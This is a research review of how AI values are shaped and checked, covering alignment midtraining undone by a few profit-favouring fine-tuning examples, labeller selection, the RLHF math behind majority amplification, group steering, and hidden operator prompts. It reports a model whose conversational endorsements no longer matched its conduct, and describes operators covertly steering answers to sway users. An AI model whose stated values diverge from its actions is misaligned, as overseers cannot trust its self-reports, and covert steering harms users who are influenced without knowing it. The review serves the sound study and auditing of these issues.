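Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that later training can easily undo this kind of effect. They trained a base model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships by following a charter, even when this costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit cut that rate to 13%.

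The two results are compatible because Baines and colleagues' examples directly contradicted the model's earlier training text, while Tice and colleagues' later training did not. That training mostly concerned other risks, such as dangerous requests and toxic language.

The altered model retained the content of the charter, and its answers in conversation endorsed it about as often as before, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to check them. Describing a rule was also much less effective than demonstrating it. Even when every fine-tuning example followed the charter, the model complied only 53% of the time with two rules that those examples never showed, compared with 19% without the charter text. This is a reason to doubt that a list of principles fully specifies how a model will behave.

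### What labels can convey

Human labels can teach a model a preference it wouldn't guess. ICM, which searches for coherent labels, failed to find a preference for poems about the sun, but a few hundred human labels could teach it. Labels could likewise teach a model a hospital's unusual rules about what staff may tell relatives.

The examples must differ on the value in question, though. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO, PPO and SimPO usually changed stances little with two popular preference datasets, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar views and differed mainly in style. When the researchers built pairs with opposite stances and marked the supportive answer as preferred, DPO raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO left it almost unchanged, probably because its KL term kept the model near its starting point.

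Labels also come from identifiable people, so outsiders can ask who they were and what instructions they had. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) collects what OpenAI published about InstructGPT's roughly 40 labellers. Three quarters were under 35 and 90% had a degree. OpenAI selected them partly for agreement with its own researchers, so their labels partly reflect the developers' judgement. OpenAI published no such information for GPT-4. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers often give only partial reasons, or none, for how they choose labellers and handle disagreement. Outsiders can audit the labelling only if the developer keeps and shares the records.

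### Few labellers and one score

Forty people cannot represent everyone who will use a model, and some of their answers may not express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked to rate something. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, so choosing whose labels to discard can change what counts as harmful.

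Even careful labellers disagree about values, and a reward model turns their disagreement into a single score. Suppose a share $p$ of labellers prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

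If 60% of labellers prefer answer A and the starting model gives both answers equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 98% of the time and rarely gives the answer that the other 40% prefer. This may partly explain why text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one answer.

Collecting more labels from the same population makes the estimate of $p$ more precise but doesn't restore the minority view. To preserve that view, a developer would have to keep the groups' labels separate or train the model to present both views.

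### Different values for different groups

A written standard can leave out a minority just as completely as human labels can, but each group can write its own standard, so no group has to accept an average.

There is some evidence that models can adapt to groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models to answer as members of six groups, such as Republicans or people with high incomes. Base models were better than tuned models at reproducing which groups were close in opinion and which were far apart. The base models made the differences about 30% too small, while the tuned models made them about twice as large as they really are. A tuned model asked to speak for a group may therefore exaggerate how much that group differs from others.

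Santurkar and colleagues had less success with older models. They prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to each group's, but the models that had matched some groups better than others still did.

Steering can also change the balance between qualities, although AlignEZ could barely separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Wicaksana and colleagues steered up to four traits at once, but the traits were risky ones, such as power-seeking and sycophancy, and the models were already tuned. Neither experiment had members of a real community judge whether the steered model served them better.

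A model can match a group's survey answers without serving the group. A Catholic patient who asks about assisted dying may want an accurate account of the law or of the Church's teaching, rather than the opinion of a typical Catholic. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so someone still has to decide who writes the group's prompt.

### Values that users cannot see

Making a model's values easy to change also makes it easier for an operator to influence people without telling them. A company could add a sentence to its prompt that favours its political allies or steers answers about its products. One person can write that sentence, whereas collecting thousands of labels for the same purpose would involve many people who might object or talk about it. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use any technique for shaping a model's values, including ordinary post-training.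 Instruction data can also change a model's stance without users knowing.

The methods differ in how easily an outsider could check them. Anyone can read a published prompt or list of principles, but it's hard to prove that the operator uses it. A reader can learn little from a steering vector, and a borrowed model may come with no record of the labels it was trained on. Because a model's behaviour can differ from the rules it endorses, an outsider would have to test it in situations where the stated values conflict with something the operator might want.
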